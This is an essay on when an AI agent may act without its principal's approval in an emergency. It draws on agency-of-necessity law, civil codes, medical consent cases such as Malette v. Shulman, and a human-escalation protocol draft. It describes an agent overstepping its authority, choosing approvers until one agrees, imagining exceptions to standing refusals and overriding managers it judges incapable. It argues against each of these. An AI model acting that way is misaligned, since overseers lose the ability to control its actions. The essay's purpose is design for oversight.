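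An AI agent has no expenses of its own, though its supplier may send a bill, so Diplock's distinction is more useful as a guide to what an agent may do when its principal knows about a problem and says nothing. Suppose the manager has read the alert about the server but has not replied. If the agent copies the threatened files to a spare disk it already controls, it is looking after what the company entrusted to it. If it hires a security firm in the company's name, it commits the company to a contract with a third party, and it can't justify this by claiming it couldn't tell anyone about the problem.

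### When the instruction is to wait

The comparison with ships' masters is imperfect because the cargo owners had usually given the master no instructions, whereas an approval rule tells an AI agent to wait. Several legal codes deal directly with agents who depart from instructions.

The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) gives an agent "power to disobey instructions" when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is "insufficient time to communicate with the principal". The wording in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) is nearly identical, and both provisions go back to a nineteenth-century draft by the New York lawyer David Dudley Field. The time requirement is met if the damage will happen tonight and the principal can't answer until tomorrow. The benefit to the principal must also be clear, so an agent that only thinks disobedience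 would probably help does not qualify.

Section 189 of the Indian Contract Act is looser. In an emergency, it lets an agent protect the principal from loss by doing whatever a person of ordinary prudence would do in their own case. In the Act's example, an agent in Calcutta who has orders to forward provisions to Cuttack may sell them in Calcutta if they would spoil on the journey. Section 189 does not mention consulting the principal, but section 214 requires an agent in difficulty to use "all reasonable diligence" to communicate with the principal and seek instructions. Instructions for an AI agent that copied only section 189 would omit this duty.

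Section 665 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, lets an agent depart from instructions if it may assume that the principal, knowing the facts, would approve. The agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. The Swiss Code of Obligations' *Compliance with instructions* (1911) is stricter, allowing a departure only if circumstances prevent the agent from getting permission and the agent can safely assume that the principal would have given it.

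German law also covers people who step in without any instructions, as when someone sees water pouring from an absent neighbour's flat. The idea comes from Roman law. Hope (1929), in *Officiousness*, quotes the emperor Justinian's explanation that people sometimes have to leave suddenly, and that nobody would look after their affairs if helpers could not recover their costs. English judges have been much less receptive to the idea. Hope quotes one who held that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs", but thought the case law was more favourable to useful volunteers than that remark suggests.

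Section 681 of the German code requires such a volunteer to notify the principal as soon as practical, and to wait for a decision unless waiting is dangerous. When waiting is dangerous, the volunteer may act without a decision but must still give notice. This rule is the best model here for an AI agent, because an agent can send a message almost instantly and so can notify its principal as it acts, even when it has only seconds to act.

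### Whether phones and email leave room for an exception

Agency of necessity arose because ships' masters could not get word home. Now that nearly everyone carries a phone, the doctrine might seem all but obsolete. An agent that can always send a message would seem never to meet the condition that it could not get instructions.

Vollans takes up this argument in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, but suggests that the main obstacle to using the doctrine is the courts' strict test of whether the action was necessary, rather than better technology. Parker had likewise expected urgency to prevent communication in many salvage cases "even in modern conditions".

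Faster communication has removed some of the old cases. A master could now telephone from the port where *The Bonaparte* lay. But even if a message arrives in a second, the person receiving it may have to wake up, and then has to understand it and decide what to do. The damage may also happen faster. Cargo took days or weeks to rot, while a program can encrypt a server's files before anyone reads the message. The case for an exception is therefore narrower than it was in 1853 for slow losses, but not necessarily for fast ones.

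Vollans also points out that outsiders who deal with an agent usually can't see whether it tried to get instructions, and English law does not let them rely on the agent's own word about its authority. An internet provider that receives an emergency order from a company's AI agent would face the same problem. A contact record that the agent cannot edit would help, especially if it came directly from the paging service. For orders with large consequences, the company should agree the agent's authority with the provider beforehand.

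### Who to contact, and how

The agent should first contact people who have authority over the particular action. A security engineer may know more about ransomware than anyone else in the company and still have no authority to take the sales system offline. The agent can ask the engineer whether this is an attack, but it needs permission to act from someone who has that authority. The company should list the deputies in advance, because an agent that chooses its own approver can keep asking until someone agrees.

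*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual's unfinished draft for an internet standard, describes one procedure for reaching a person who can decide. The controlling software, which is separate from the agent, sends a request to named people in a fixed order and accepts signed decisions only from them. Each person has at least 60 seconds to answer. If they don't, the software must notify the next person within 30 seconds.

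Contacting people in a fixed order prevents confusion but can be expensive. With five people on the list and the minimum wait for each, the system needs at least five minutes to try them all, and up to seven if every handover takes the full 30 seconds. At the $5,000 a minute used earlier for the server, that would cost $25,000 to $35,000. Ringing all five at once and allowing them a minute would cost $5,000. It would also wake five people who might disagree, so the company has to decide beforehand whose answer counts. Otherwise the agent will choose, and it may pick the answer that lets it finish its task. The agent should ring everybody at once when each minute is expensive, but one person at a time is fine for slow losses.

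The channel matters as much as the list. At 03:00, an email is much less likely to wake a manager than a phone call. If the server under attack also runs the company's email, the alert may never be delivered, or the attackers may read it. So at least one channel should not depend on the failing system. The agent should also check whether each message arrived. Sato's system records deliveries and failed deliveries separately, but when delivery isn't confirmed, it still counts the person's time to answer from the attempt. That is too generous to the agent, since someone whose phone never rang has had no chance to respond.

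AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, says reviewers need the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences, as well as the proposed action. The main points should be easy to find, with the full record stored elsewhere. In an emergency, the message has to be very short. For the server, it might read: "A program has been encrypting files on server 4 since 02:51. It could be ransomware or a backup job. We may be losing $5,000 of files a minute. Did anyone schedule this? If not, may I disconnect the server? Orders will stop until I reconnect it."

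This message mentions the innocent explanation because a manager who reads only about ransomware will probably approve anything. It also asks a factual question that someone can answer from memory. A reply such as "No, that's the new backup" takes five seconds to type and would prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

How long the agent should keep trying depends on how fast the loss grows and how likely the principal is to answer in time. For the man with chest pain, the agent should ask aloud whether to call an ambulance, ring his phone once, and stop trying after perhaps half a minute. Calling other people would not help if nobody else can consent for him. For the woman in hospital whose right to appeal lapses at midnight, the agent should start days before and try the ward's telephone as well as her own, because if it first asks at 23:50, it will have missed most of its chances to reach her.

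While a request is open, Sato's system lets the agent read records and plan, so it can have the disconnection ready to run as soon as someone approves. Other precautions may work badly in an emergency. In one of Sato's examples, a tired manager starts approving purchases in under three seconds each, and the system blocks further approvals for 30 minutes so that the manager can rest. That is sensible for purchasing, but a wave of alerts during an attack might trigger the same block, and at $5,000 a minute the delay would cost $150,000 unless somebody else could take over.

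### When nobody answers

AWS warns against stalling indefinitely and recommends a time limit, a second reviewer and then a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". Sato's system also tries other people first. When one person's time to respond runs out, the system can pass the request to the next person, suspend the work, end the session or, in limited cases, approve the action automatically. Automatic approval must pass a policy check and is never available for actions the organisation has marked as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the system can only suspend the work or end the session.

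Most of the designs described earlier also stop or hold when no person replies. The meeting assistants that Scerri and colleagues built were an exception, because they could eventually decide by themselves. Whether the agent stops or holds makes no difference to the files on the server, since the program keeps encrypting them either way. But when the manager wakes at 03:20, a held request can be approved at once, while a session that has ended has to be started again.

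Sato's rule has another drawback in an attack. While a request is open, the system blocks every change to the thing the request concerns, whatever the ordinary policy allows. If that thing is the server, the agent could not disconnect it, even temporarily. Sato recognises that an attacker who can trigger requests can use them to freeze the system, and requires limits on how often some of them can occur. Those limits make such freezing harder, but a single genuine request could still delay the defence during an attack. The block guarantees that nothing changes without the reviewer's knowledge, and a company could keep most of that guarantee by exempting only a few named protective steps from the block.

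Silence is not approval. Under section 675g of the German Civil Code, a customer's silence can count as consent to a change in a payment contract only if the customer agreed to that arrangement beforehand. The payment company must also propose each change at least two months ahead, explain what silence will mean, and tell the customer that they can leave free of charge. A sleeping manager has made no such agreement and received no such notice. The agent can't create consent by adding "I will disconnect the server unless you object" to its message, although the warning is still useful to anyone who is awake.

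The company could instead authorise the agent in advance to disconnect a server if nobody replies to an attack alert within ten minutes. The lack of a reply then only meets one of the conditions of that authorisation. Sato similarly requires an organisation to decide, before any request arises, what will happen when a time limit runs out, so that nobody can improvise it then.

Silence is not refusal either. After a proper attempt to reach people, it suggests that no instructions will come in time, which is one of Slade's four conditions. It does not show that the attack is real or that disconnection is reasonable. How much it shows also depends on what happened to the message:

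| What the agent learns | What it can conclude | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The message was not delivered | Nothing about the principal's wishes | Try another channel |
| The message arrived, but nobody seems to have read it | An answer may not come in time | Try the next person, then consider the exception |
| Somebody read it but did not reply | They may be thinking or checking | Follow up and keep looking after what it already holds |
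| "Looking into it" | The principal has taken over the decision | Wait, and report if the loss speeds up |
| "No" | The principal has decided | Do not act |

The hardest of these cases is a manager who has read the message and not replied. Slade's condition covers being unable to obtain instructions as well as being unable to communicate, so it might apply here. Diplock described the requirement only as an inability to communicate, which would rule this case out. The stricter reading is safer for an AI agent, at least for anything beyond routine care of the files, because the manager may be on the phone to the one colleague who knows what the program is, and the agent can't see that. If the company wants its agent to act after a read message goes unanswered, it should set a time limit for that case in advance.

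A principal who replies "Looking into it" has decided to investigate, even if the agent believes that files are disappearing every minute. The exception is for cases where the principal can't decide in time, so it doesn't apply here. The agent can send a new estimate of the losses and ask again, but it can't act without approval just because it thinks the principal is too slow.

Answers can also arrive after the agent has acted. Sato's system rejects any decision on a closed request, which stops anyone from using an old approval twice. But an agent that has acted under an emergency exception needs to keep accepting answers. If the manager wakes at 04:00 and explains that the program was a backup, the agent should be able to reconnect the server.

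## Judging what the principal would have approved

If nobody answers in time, the agent has to judge whether its principal would have approved. Hospitals face the same question when patients arrive unconscious. Medical law also covers patients who left instructions against treatment that might save them, a situation that rarely arose in the old shipping cases.

### When doctors may treat without consent

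A doctor who treats a competent adult without consent commits battery, even if the treatment helps. The emergency exception applies when the patient can't decide, delay would risk death or serious harm, no one authorized to decide for the patient is available, and the doctor has no reason to think the patient would refuse.

Section 892D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions for emergency treatment without consent. The first, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted in *Shine v. Vega* (1999), is that it must be "necessary or apparently necessary" to act before there is an opportunity to get consent from the patient or somebody empowered to consent for them. The second is that the doctor must have no reason to believe the patient would decline if given the chance. The doctor therefore doesn't have to prove that the patient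 would have said yes.

Other versions are stricter. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) quotes a textbook by Prosser and Keeton, which requires both that a reasonable person would consent and that this patient probably would. Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* quotes a draft of the third Restatement, under which the danger must also substantially outweigh the person's interest in being left alone.

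Two Canadian cases show how urgent the need must be. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found that the patient's left testicle was badly damaged and removed it. According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, the court dismissed the patient's claim because neither he nor the surgeon had anticipated the condition and the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a Caesarean section found fibroid tumours in the woman's uterus and tied her Fallopian tubes. As Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy* explains, the doctor thought a future pregnancy might be dangerous. But that danger was not immediate, so the doctor could have let her wake up and decide, and she won her case.

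Siebrasse (1989), commenting on the later case *Malette v. Shulman*, draws the test from *Murray*. A surgeon who finds an unexpected problem may go beyond what the patient approved only if it would be unreasonable not to, not because it would be "more convenient".

Like these surgeons, AI agents will often have approval for one job and discover a second problem while doing it. Suppose an agent has permission to replace a failing disk and discovers that a second disk, holding the only copy of some records, will fail within minutes. Copying those records resembles *Marshall*, whereas deleting a folder of old files it finds because the server is already offline resembles *Murray*, even if the company would have had to delete them eventually.

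### The card in Georgette Malette's purse

In June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash that had killed her husband. David Shulman, the family doctor on duty, gave her fluids to support her blood pressure. A nurse then found a signed card in her purse, undated and unwitnessed. On it, Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and asked for no blood "under any circumstances". She added that she fully realised the implications, and she listed the blood substitutes she would accept.

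A surgeon agreed with Shulman that it was vital to maintain Malette's blood volume. When her condition became critical, Shulman transfused her himself, knowing about the card. About three hours later, her daughter arrived, told him that her mother would not want blood, and signed a document prohibiting it. Shulman refused to follow the daughter's instructions. He didn't know whether Malette had changed her beliefs, whether her family or friends had pressed her to sign the card, or whether she would have changed her mind on hearing that she might die.

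Malette recovered well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith, and that the treatment might well have saved her life. He still held that the treatment was battery and awarded her $20,000.

Siebrasse criticized this judgment before it went to appeal. Malette would most probably have died without the blood, so Siebrasse argued that the award implied she was $20,000 worse off alive than dead. The judge had also found no rational basis in the evidence for doubting the card. Siebrasse thought the judge had confused whether a doubt looks rational afterwards with whether a reasonable person would have had it in that emergency room.

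Judges had made similar life-or-death decisions under similar pressure. Siebrasse counted at least 16 reported American cases in which patients, nearly all of them competent, refused blood in person. In 11 of them, the judge ordered a transfusion anyway. If judges couldn't follow a patient's spoken refusal, it seemed unfair to require a busy doctor to follow a written one. Siebrasse also worried that doctors who feared being sued would hesitate to transfuse patients who had no objection to blood.

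Siebrasse accepted that Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse blood in an emergency, but saw a difficulty in communicating the refusal. Most people want to live, so a doctor needs more than a printed card to be convinced that a patient would rather die than accept blood. Siebrasse thought doctors could reasonably be expected to comply if a group of Witnesses had visited the local hospital to explain their beliefs and one of them arrived unconscious with a card soon afterwards. In a similar case, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had held that only a conscious decision at the time could override medical necessity, a rule Siebrasse considered too rigid.

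The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed Shulman's appeal in 1990. If Malette had not carried a card refusing blood, he could have assumed that she would want what a reasonable person would want, and given her a transfusion. The emergency exception gives a doctor limited authority to decide what the patient has not decided, so it did not cover a transfusion that Malette had already refused.

Shulman's lawyer argued that a refusal shouldn't count unless a doctor has first explained the risks. The court replied that Malette had written her instructions for exactly those situations in which no doctor could advise her. It also rejected the doubts about her faith and state of mind as speculation. Shulman could have treated her as an ordinary emergency patient if he'd had real evidence that the card did not express her wishes, but he had none, and her carrying the card was evidence that she still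 meant it. The court kept the award at $20,000, though it saw some merit in the argument for a nominal sum. It added that a doctor who obeys such a card is not responsible if the patient dies.

The appeal court's rule suits an AI agent better than Siebrasse's does. Siebrasse's case for leniency depends largely on how an emergency affects a doctor's judgement, but a program can check a list of standing orders in well under a second, even in an emergency. Siebrasse's point about communication still applies, because an agent can misread an unusual or badly worded order as easily as a person can. But a company can address this more easily than a Jehovah's Witness can, by stating when an order applies, why it exists and whether it holds in an emergency, and by testing whether the agent has understood it.

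The case leaves open what happens when a refusal endangers other people, because Malette was risking only her own life. The court noted that the state may sometimes override a patient to protect the public, but the court did not give doctors a general power to do so.

### Patients who are awake and object

Doctors can question a patient who is awake and objecting, unlike an unconscious patient with a card. Craig Miller arrived at Rhode Island Hospital in 1987 after a car crash, with cuts to his face, bruised ribs and a blood-alcohol level of 0.233, the equivalent of about 16 drinks. His doctors wanted to cut into his abdomen and wash it out to look for internal bleeding. By his account, he told them not to and tried to get up. Staff then strapped him down and anaesthetised him. He woke with a three-inch incision and left the next morning against medical advice.

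The doctors were following a hospital protocol for accident victims with more than 0.10 alcohol in their blood. They argued that a drunk patient may not feel the pain that would reveal a fatal injury. A jury awarded Miller $10,000 in compensation, but the trial judge had told it that drunkenness doesn't affect a person's capacity to consent. In *Miller v. Rhode Island Hosp* (1993), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial. It said the right test was whether Miller could reasonably understand his condition, the proposed treatment, and the risks of having it or going without. The court left it to a new jury to decide whether Miller met that test and whether there was an emergency. It also held that a doctor must respect a capable patient's refusal "even in an emergency".

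Massachusetts adopted the same rule in *Shine v. Vega*. Catherine Shine, who was 29 and had had asthma most of her life, went to a Boston hospital in 1990 on condition that she receive only oxygen. A doctor decided she needed a tube in her windpipe. She refused and ran for the exit, but staff caught her and tied her down. A second blood test then showed some improvement, but the doctor inserted the tube without reading it, about 45 minutes after staff had restrained her. Her family said she became terrified of hospitals. Two years later, she had another severe attack, did not want to go to hospital, and died.

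The trial judge had told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected that instruction and ordered a new trial. It said the jury should first have decided whether Shine was capable of consenting and, if she wasn't, whether the doctor could have asked her family. Her father had urged the staff by telephone from England that morning to listen to her.

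A patient's refusal also still applies after the patient loses consciousness. LSU Law's *Refusal of Care* says a doctor who disagrees with a refusal must contest it when the patient makes it, and may not wait until the patient passes out and then call it an emergency. In *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* (1935), a surgeon amputated a patient's injured hand although the patient had told the surgeon not to. PastPaperHero's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* says the operation was necessary and competently done, but the surgeon lost his fee and had to pay modest damages.

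An agent could easily do what LSU Law describes. Suppose the manager refuses at 22:00 to let it shut down a suspicious program and then goes to bed. At 03:00 the program is still running and the manager can't be reached, but the refusal still applies. If something important has changed, such as files starting to disappear, the agent should reconsider whether the manager would approve. Even then, it should treat the refusal as still in force unless the manager plainly gave it on the assumption that this would not happen.

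An agent should not disregard a manager who sounds drunk, confused or half asleep, though Miller's case might lead designers to allow it. Doctors can examine a patient, and a court can later review their judgement, but an agent has only a few typed words to go on. If it may declare its principal incapable, it can override any refusal it disagrees with. When a manager's reply makes no sense, the agent should ask again and then call the next person on the list.

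### What "implied consent" can mean

Lawyers often say that an unconscious patient has given "implied consent", and developers could easily say the same of an agent's principal. Simons argues that the phrase covers several different things and is unhelpful. In a later paper, he calls it too vague to be useful (abstract reproduced in LexBlog, 2026).

People can consent through their conduct. A patient who turns up for an annual check-up is willing to have the doctor listen to their chest, even if neither of them mentions it. Simons calls this inferred consent and counts it as actual consent. An agent can rely on it too. If the manager opens the agent's request, asks how long the server would be offline and then logs every customer out, the agent has good evidence that the manager has decided to approve it.

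A person's conduct can also mislead others about whether they have agreed. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), a ship passenger held up her arm and a doctor vaccinated her. She later sued, but a doctor can act on what a patient appears to agree to. Simons calls this apparent consent, and it protects a person who reasonably but mistakenly believed that someone had agreed.

Neither idea covers the unconscious patient, who has done nothing that anyone could take for agreement. Hypothetical consent is a prediction that someone would have agreed if asked. Presumed consent is a legal rule that lets a person act on such a prediction, sometimes with very little evidence about the individual. Simons uses the two names for the same category, but an agent's designers should distinguish them, because an agent may correctly predict that its principal would have agreed and still have no rule that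 lets it act on that prediction.

According to Simons, a good prediction that someone would consent is never enough to act on. The person acting also needs a justification for going ahead without an answer. Otherwise, doctors could stop asking patients for consent whenever they knew what most patients choose. For small things, custom can be justification enough, as when someone puts a sleeping bag over a friend who is shivering in their sleep. For serious ones, Simons quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who required overwhelming evidence that the person would agree, no time to ask, and a serious loss to prevent, not just a benefit to provide.

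When the man with chest pain told his household agent that his chest hurt, he may have been asking for help, but people also complain of pain without wanting an ambulance. His words are weak evidence that he actually consented to the call, but good evidence about what he would want. The agent should record that he didn't answer and that it predicted he would agree, rather than record that he agreed.

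### Whether hypothetical consent is consent at all

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a prediction that someone would have consented has no authority of its own. Counterfactual consent, he wrote, "is not some pale form of consent. It is no consent at all." He was criticising political theories that justify institutions by what people would have agreed to, but his argument applies more widely. In his example, a man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

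If Dworkin is right, "she would have agreed" only points to her reasons for agreeing, such as staying alive, and those reasons have to justify the treatment by themselves. Many judges have come close to this view. In *Marshall v. Curry*, the Chief Justice of Nova Scotia preferred to "put consent altogether out of the case" and rest the surgeon's defence on a duty to save the patient's life or health. The Ontario Court of Appeal also thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege than to say that the patient has impliedly consented.

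The privilege view describes what happened more accurately, since nobody agreed to anything. But if the patient's welfare were the whole justification, Shulman should have won. He had an emergency, a patient who couldn't speak and a treatment that probably saved her life. He lost because he had reason to believe she would refuse. So although necessity may give the doctor authority, the patient's probable wishes still limit it.

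Simons defends hypothetical consent as a useful second best, for use only when actual consent can't be obtained. He takes up the philosopher David Enoch's suggestion to ask why actual consent matters in a given case, and then whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. Enoch concludes that some hypothetical refusals deserve more weight than others. A Christian Scientist who would refuse a transfusion on religious grounds has a stronger claim than a patient who would refuse only from fear of needles, since the fear is not part of who that patient wants to be. Simons finds this partly persuasive but doesn't want the law to adopt it. He thinks doctors should obey either patient's refusal if there is adequate proof that the patient would refuse under any circumstances.

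Simons's position is safer for AI agents, because an agent allowed to rank its principal's reasons would soon find some of them shallow. It might judge a manager's dislike of late-night shutdowns to be as shallow as a fear of needles.

Enoch's question still matters for a company. The company wants its agent to get approval partly because managers know things the agent doesn't, and a good prediction can partly make up for that. It also wants a person to make the decision and answer for it, which no prediction can provide. An emergency exception fills most of this gap, because somebody with authority has actually agreed to let the agent judge what the company would want, and is answerable for agreeing. The prediction is one condition of that permission. Without such a rule, Dworkin's objection applies in full, because the agent has only its own opinion about what people would have said.

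### How well people predict each other's wishes

Relatives often have to make these predictions for patients. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses and their relatives or chosen representatives guessed their answers. Across nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, the guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

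*Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) reports similar results from a randomised trial of 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each with a chosen representative. Before guessing what the patient would want, some representatives saw a directive the patient had written, and some also discussed it with the patient. Neither step made their guesses significantly more accurate. But when the patient had never written a directive before, discussion left people feeling that the representative understood the patient better.

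An agent with years of its principal's messages could have the same problem. The messages might make it more confident without making it more accurate, and that confidence would lead it to act.

Guessing that a patient wants what most people want can work about as well as asking someone close to the patient, as *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do* (Smucker et al., 2000) found among elderly patients. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposed training a language model on an individual's own writings and records. Such a model would be worth using only if it beat the majority guess, including for people with unusual wishes, because a predictor can score well overall while being wrong about nearly every Jehovah's Witness.

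These studies used imagined illnesses, and a patient's own answers can change over time, so the 68% figure may understate how well relatives know patients. The studies also asked about hard choices on which reasonable people differ. Companies probably agree much more about whether to stop ransomware.

For the server at 03:00, even a mediocre prediction of what the manager would approve is good enough for some actions. Suppose ten minutes have passed without a reply, so that on the earlier figures the agent needs about a 4% chance of approval to disconnect the server and 62% to wipe it. The agent is 80% sure of an attack. It had assumed that the manager would certainly approve if the attack was real, but it now thinks approval in that case is only 68% likely. This lowers the overall chance of approval from 80% to about 54%, which is still well above the threshold for disconnecting the server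 but below the threshold for wiping it.

Emergency medical research offers some evidence about whether people approve afterwards of decisions made without their consent. American rules allow a few trials to enrol patients with life-threatening conditions without consent when there is no time to ask. For *Patients' Perspectives of Enrollment in Research Without Consent*, Dickert and colleagues (2015) interviewed 85 patients and relatives about one such trial, which tested the hormone progesterone on people with serious brain injuries. About four in five found it acceptable that the researchers had enrolled the patient without asking.

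That is encouraging, but roughly one in five did not accept it, and researchers can't interview patients who died. People may also approve of a decision more readily once they have lived with it. If an agent's predictions of approval were right four times in five, principals would still object to one in five of the actions it based on them.

### The order in which an agent should look

The medical cases suggest that the agent should look first for a prior refusal, then for the principal's stated preferences, then for what the principal decided in similar cases, and only after that ask what a reasonable principal would want. A refusal comes first because it is the principal's own decision, which the agent should follow. This order doesn't depend on more specific evidence always being a better predictor of what the principal would want, which the studies of relatives give some reason to doubt.

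For the same reason, the agent can't treat a prior refusal as one more number in the calculation. Suppose the server under attack runs the company's payments, and the finance director has left a standing order never to interrupt the payment system. The agent is 80% sure of an attack and thinks there is a 10% chance that the director would make an exception, so the chance of approval is 8%. Even if a mistaken interruption would cost $100,000, twice the earlier figure, the threshold with $1.25 million at stake is only about 7%. Under the formula, the agent would disconnect the server while believing that the director would almost certainly forbid it. So the agent must check for refusals before it calculates anything, and if one applies, it must leave the server connected.

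The agent still has to work out whether the order applies. "Never interrupt the payment system" is less clear than Malette's card, because the director may have been thinking of routine updates on a busy shopping day. The Ontario Court of Appeal distinguished real evidence about someone's wishes from speculation about them, and an agent can do the same:

| What the agent finds | What it should conclude about disconnecting the payment server |
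|---|---|
| "Never interrupt the payment system, even during an attack" | The director has refused |
| "Never interrupt the payment system", with no explanation | The director has refused, even if the agent can imagine an exception |
| The same words in a manual on scheduled updates | The order probably covers only updates, but interruptions are clearly expensive |
| A later memo letting the security team stop payments during an attack | The security team may approve this, so the agent should call them |
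| No order about payments | Nobody has refused, and the agent should look at stated preferences |

Under the rule in the second row, the company will sometimes lose a server that the director would gladly have disconnected. It is still the better rule, because an agent trying to finish its task can imagine an exception to almost any order. The refusal covers only what the director refused, so the agent can keep calling people, and it can disconnect other machines under the ordinary exception if that doesn't interrupt payments.

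If the principal has not refused, the agent next considers stated preferences. For example, the company might have written that protecting customer records matters more than staying online. This is good evidence of what the company would say, though it isn't permission to disconnect anything. Statements deserve more weight when they are recent, specific, or made by people with authority over the system, while a manager's joke about shutting down the system deserves very little.

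The agent needs to be more careful with past decisions. If the manager has approved disconnecting a server three times, each time for a test machine during office hours, the agent still knows little about whether the manager would approve disconnecting a live server at night. Approvals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people often approve requests without reading them. A refusal is more informative, especially if it includes a reason. Past approvals can help the agent predict the manager's answer, but they can't replace it.

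If the records don't show what the principal would want, the agent has to ask what a reasonable principal in that position would want. LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception* bases the medical rule on the same idea, that a reasonable person wouldn't want to go without necessary care just because they were too ill to consent. For a company, the standard should be what competent firms in the same business do during an attack, not what the agent would do if the server were its own. The agent should look as hard for reasons the principal would refuse as for reasons it would approve. At 03:00, reasons to refuse might include a product launch in the morning or a hospital that depends on the server.

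The household agent can go through the same questions in a few seconds. If the man once told it never to call an ambulance for him, it should not call one. If he only asked it to keep his medical history from his employer, he hasn't told it not to share that history with an ambulance crew. If the agent knows nothing else about his wishes, it should assume he wants an ambulance, as most people with chest pain would, and call one.

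The finance director can remove most of the doubt about the payment system by stating in the order whether it still applies if waiting for approval could destroy the company's files. A company should have its agent ask about this whenever somebody gives it an order containing "never", while there is plenty of time to answer.

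## Choosing the smallest action that stops the loss

Even when an agent has good reason to think its principal would want something done, an emergency exception covers only what can't wait. The agent has to stop the encryption at 03:00, but the company can decide in the morning whether to wipe the server, restore it from backups or pay a ransom. The doctor in *Murray v. McMurchy* lost the case for making a decision that could have waited.

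A holding action is a limited and preferably reversible step that stops a loss and leaves the main decision to the principal. The agent can justify it with weaker evidence than a more drastic step would require, as the thresholds for disconnecting and wiping the server showed. The agent can also predict more reliably whether the principal would approve. Managers might argue for a week about paying a ransom, but nearly all of them would want the files to stop disappearing while they decided.

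### Holding actions in practice

For the woman in hospital whose right to appeal lapses at midnight, the holding action is a protective filing, which serves only to preserve a legal right. The agent sends the tribunal a short notice of appeal, explains that she is in hospital and has not confirmed it, and leaves out the arguments it has drafted. She can withdraw the notice if she doesn't want to appeal. A request for more time would commit her to even less, but the tribunal might refuse it after the deadline has passed, so it is safer to send both the notice and the request.

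The agent has to check that withdrawing the notice would put her back where she started. She may not get a filing fee back, and if the tribunal can reduce her benefit as well as increase it, she needs to be able to withdraw before it does. The agent must not sign in her name or say that she approved the notice, even though the tribunal might reject a filing without her signature.

For the server, the holding action is to disconnect it without wiping it. This stops attackers from controlling the program remotely or reaching other machines. But if the program is already running, it may be able to keep encrypting the server's own files without a network, so the agent may have to pause it too.

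For the man with chest pain, the holding action is to call an ambulance. The agent tells the ambulance service his address, what he said about his chest, and that he has stopped answering. It can withhold the rest of his medical history until the crew needs a specific detail. The agent can't take back the call, but the main decision is still the man's, because he can refuse treatment if he is awake when the crew arrives.

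### From a warning to an irreversible step

When several holding actions are available, the agent should choose the one that interferes least. NHI Management Group's *Should organisations allow AI systems to execute response actions directly?* (2026), practical guidance from a trade publisher, recommends starting with reversible actions and leaving data deletion to people. A fuller order of preference would be to warn people first, then preserve evidence and copies, pause the activity, isolate the system, and take an irreversible step only as a last resort.

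| Step | What the agent does to the server | Harm if the program is a backup job | What the step may fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Rings the manager and alerts other staff | Somebody loses sleep | The encryption |
| Preserve | Copies untouched files and saves the logs | Almost none | The loss of files it hasn't copied yet |
| Pause | Suspends the program | The backup finishes late | Other copies of the program |
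| Isolate | Cuts the network connection | Orders stop until it reconnects | A program already running on the server |
| Irreversible step | Wipes the server | The company loses the files | Attackers who have already moved to another machine |

The agent should go straight to the mildest of these steps that is likely to stop the loss, because losses would continue while it tried each one in turn. It can warn people and copy files at the same time.

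Even copying files can do harm. If the agent writes newly encrypted files over last night's good backup, it destroys a copy that could have restored them. It should write to separate storage that the suspicious program can't reach. If the files are confidential, that storage needs the same protection as the original.

The need to preserve evidence also affects the choice between later steps. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), notes that pulling the power plug destroys the contents of a computer's memory. Isolating the computer over the network preserves them and lets security staff keep investigating remotely. Switching off a server could erase the evidence that would show whether there was an attack, even though it may look like a cautious way to stop one.

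### When there is no holding action

Some choices have no middle option. Suppose an agent operates the gates of a dam during a flood. Opening them will flood the farms below, while keeping them shut may cause the dam to fail. The agent can warn people downstream, but it would still have to compare two irreversible losses under time pressure, when its estimates are least reliable. An operator who can foresee such a choice should settle it beforehand, for instance by fixing the water level at which the gates open.

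The agent should still look for a smaller step before concluding that none exists. A buyer's agent with an offer that expires at midnight can ask the seller for another day, or accept subject to the buyer's approval. An agent with perishable goods may be able to refrigerate them instead of selling them. If the seller refuses or the cold store is full, the agent has to choose between the main actions, which requires much stronger evidence than a holding action.

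A step can also cause irreversible harm even when the agent can undo the step itself. Suppose the server it isolates belongs to a hospital and holds records of patients' drug allergies. The agent can reconnect the server in a minute with every file intact, but a nurse who couldn't open a record while it was offline may already have given a patient the wrong drug. Before treating isolation as reversible, the agent has to know who uses the system and what they would do without it.

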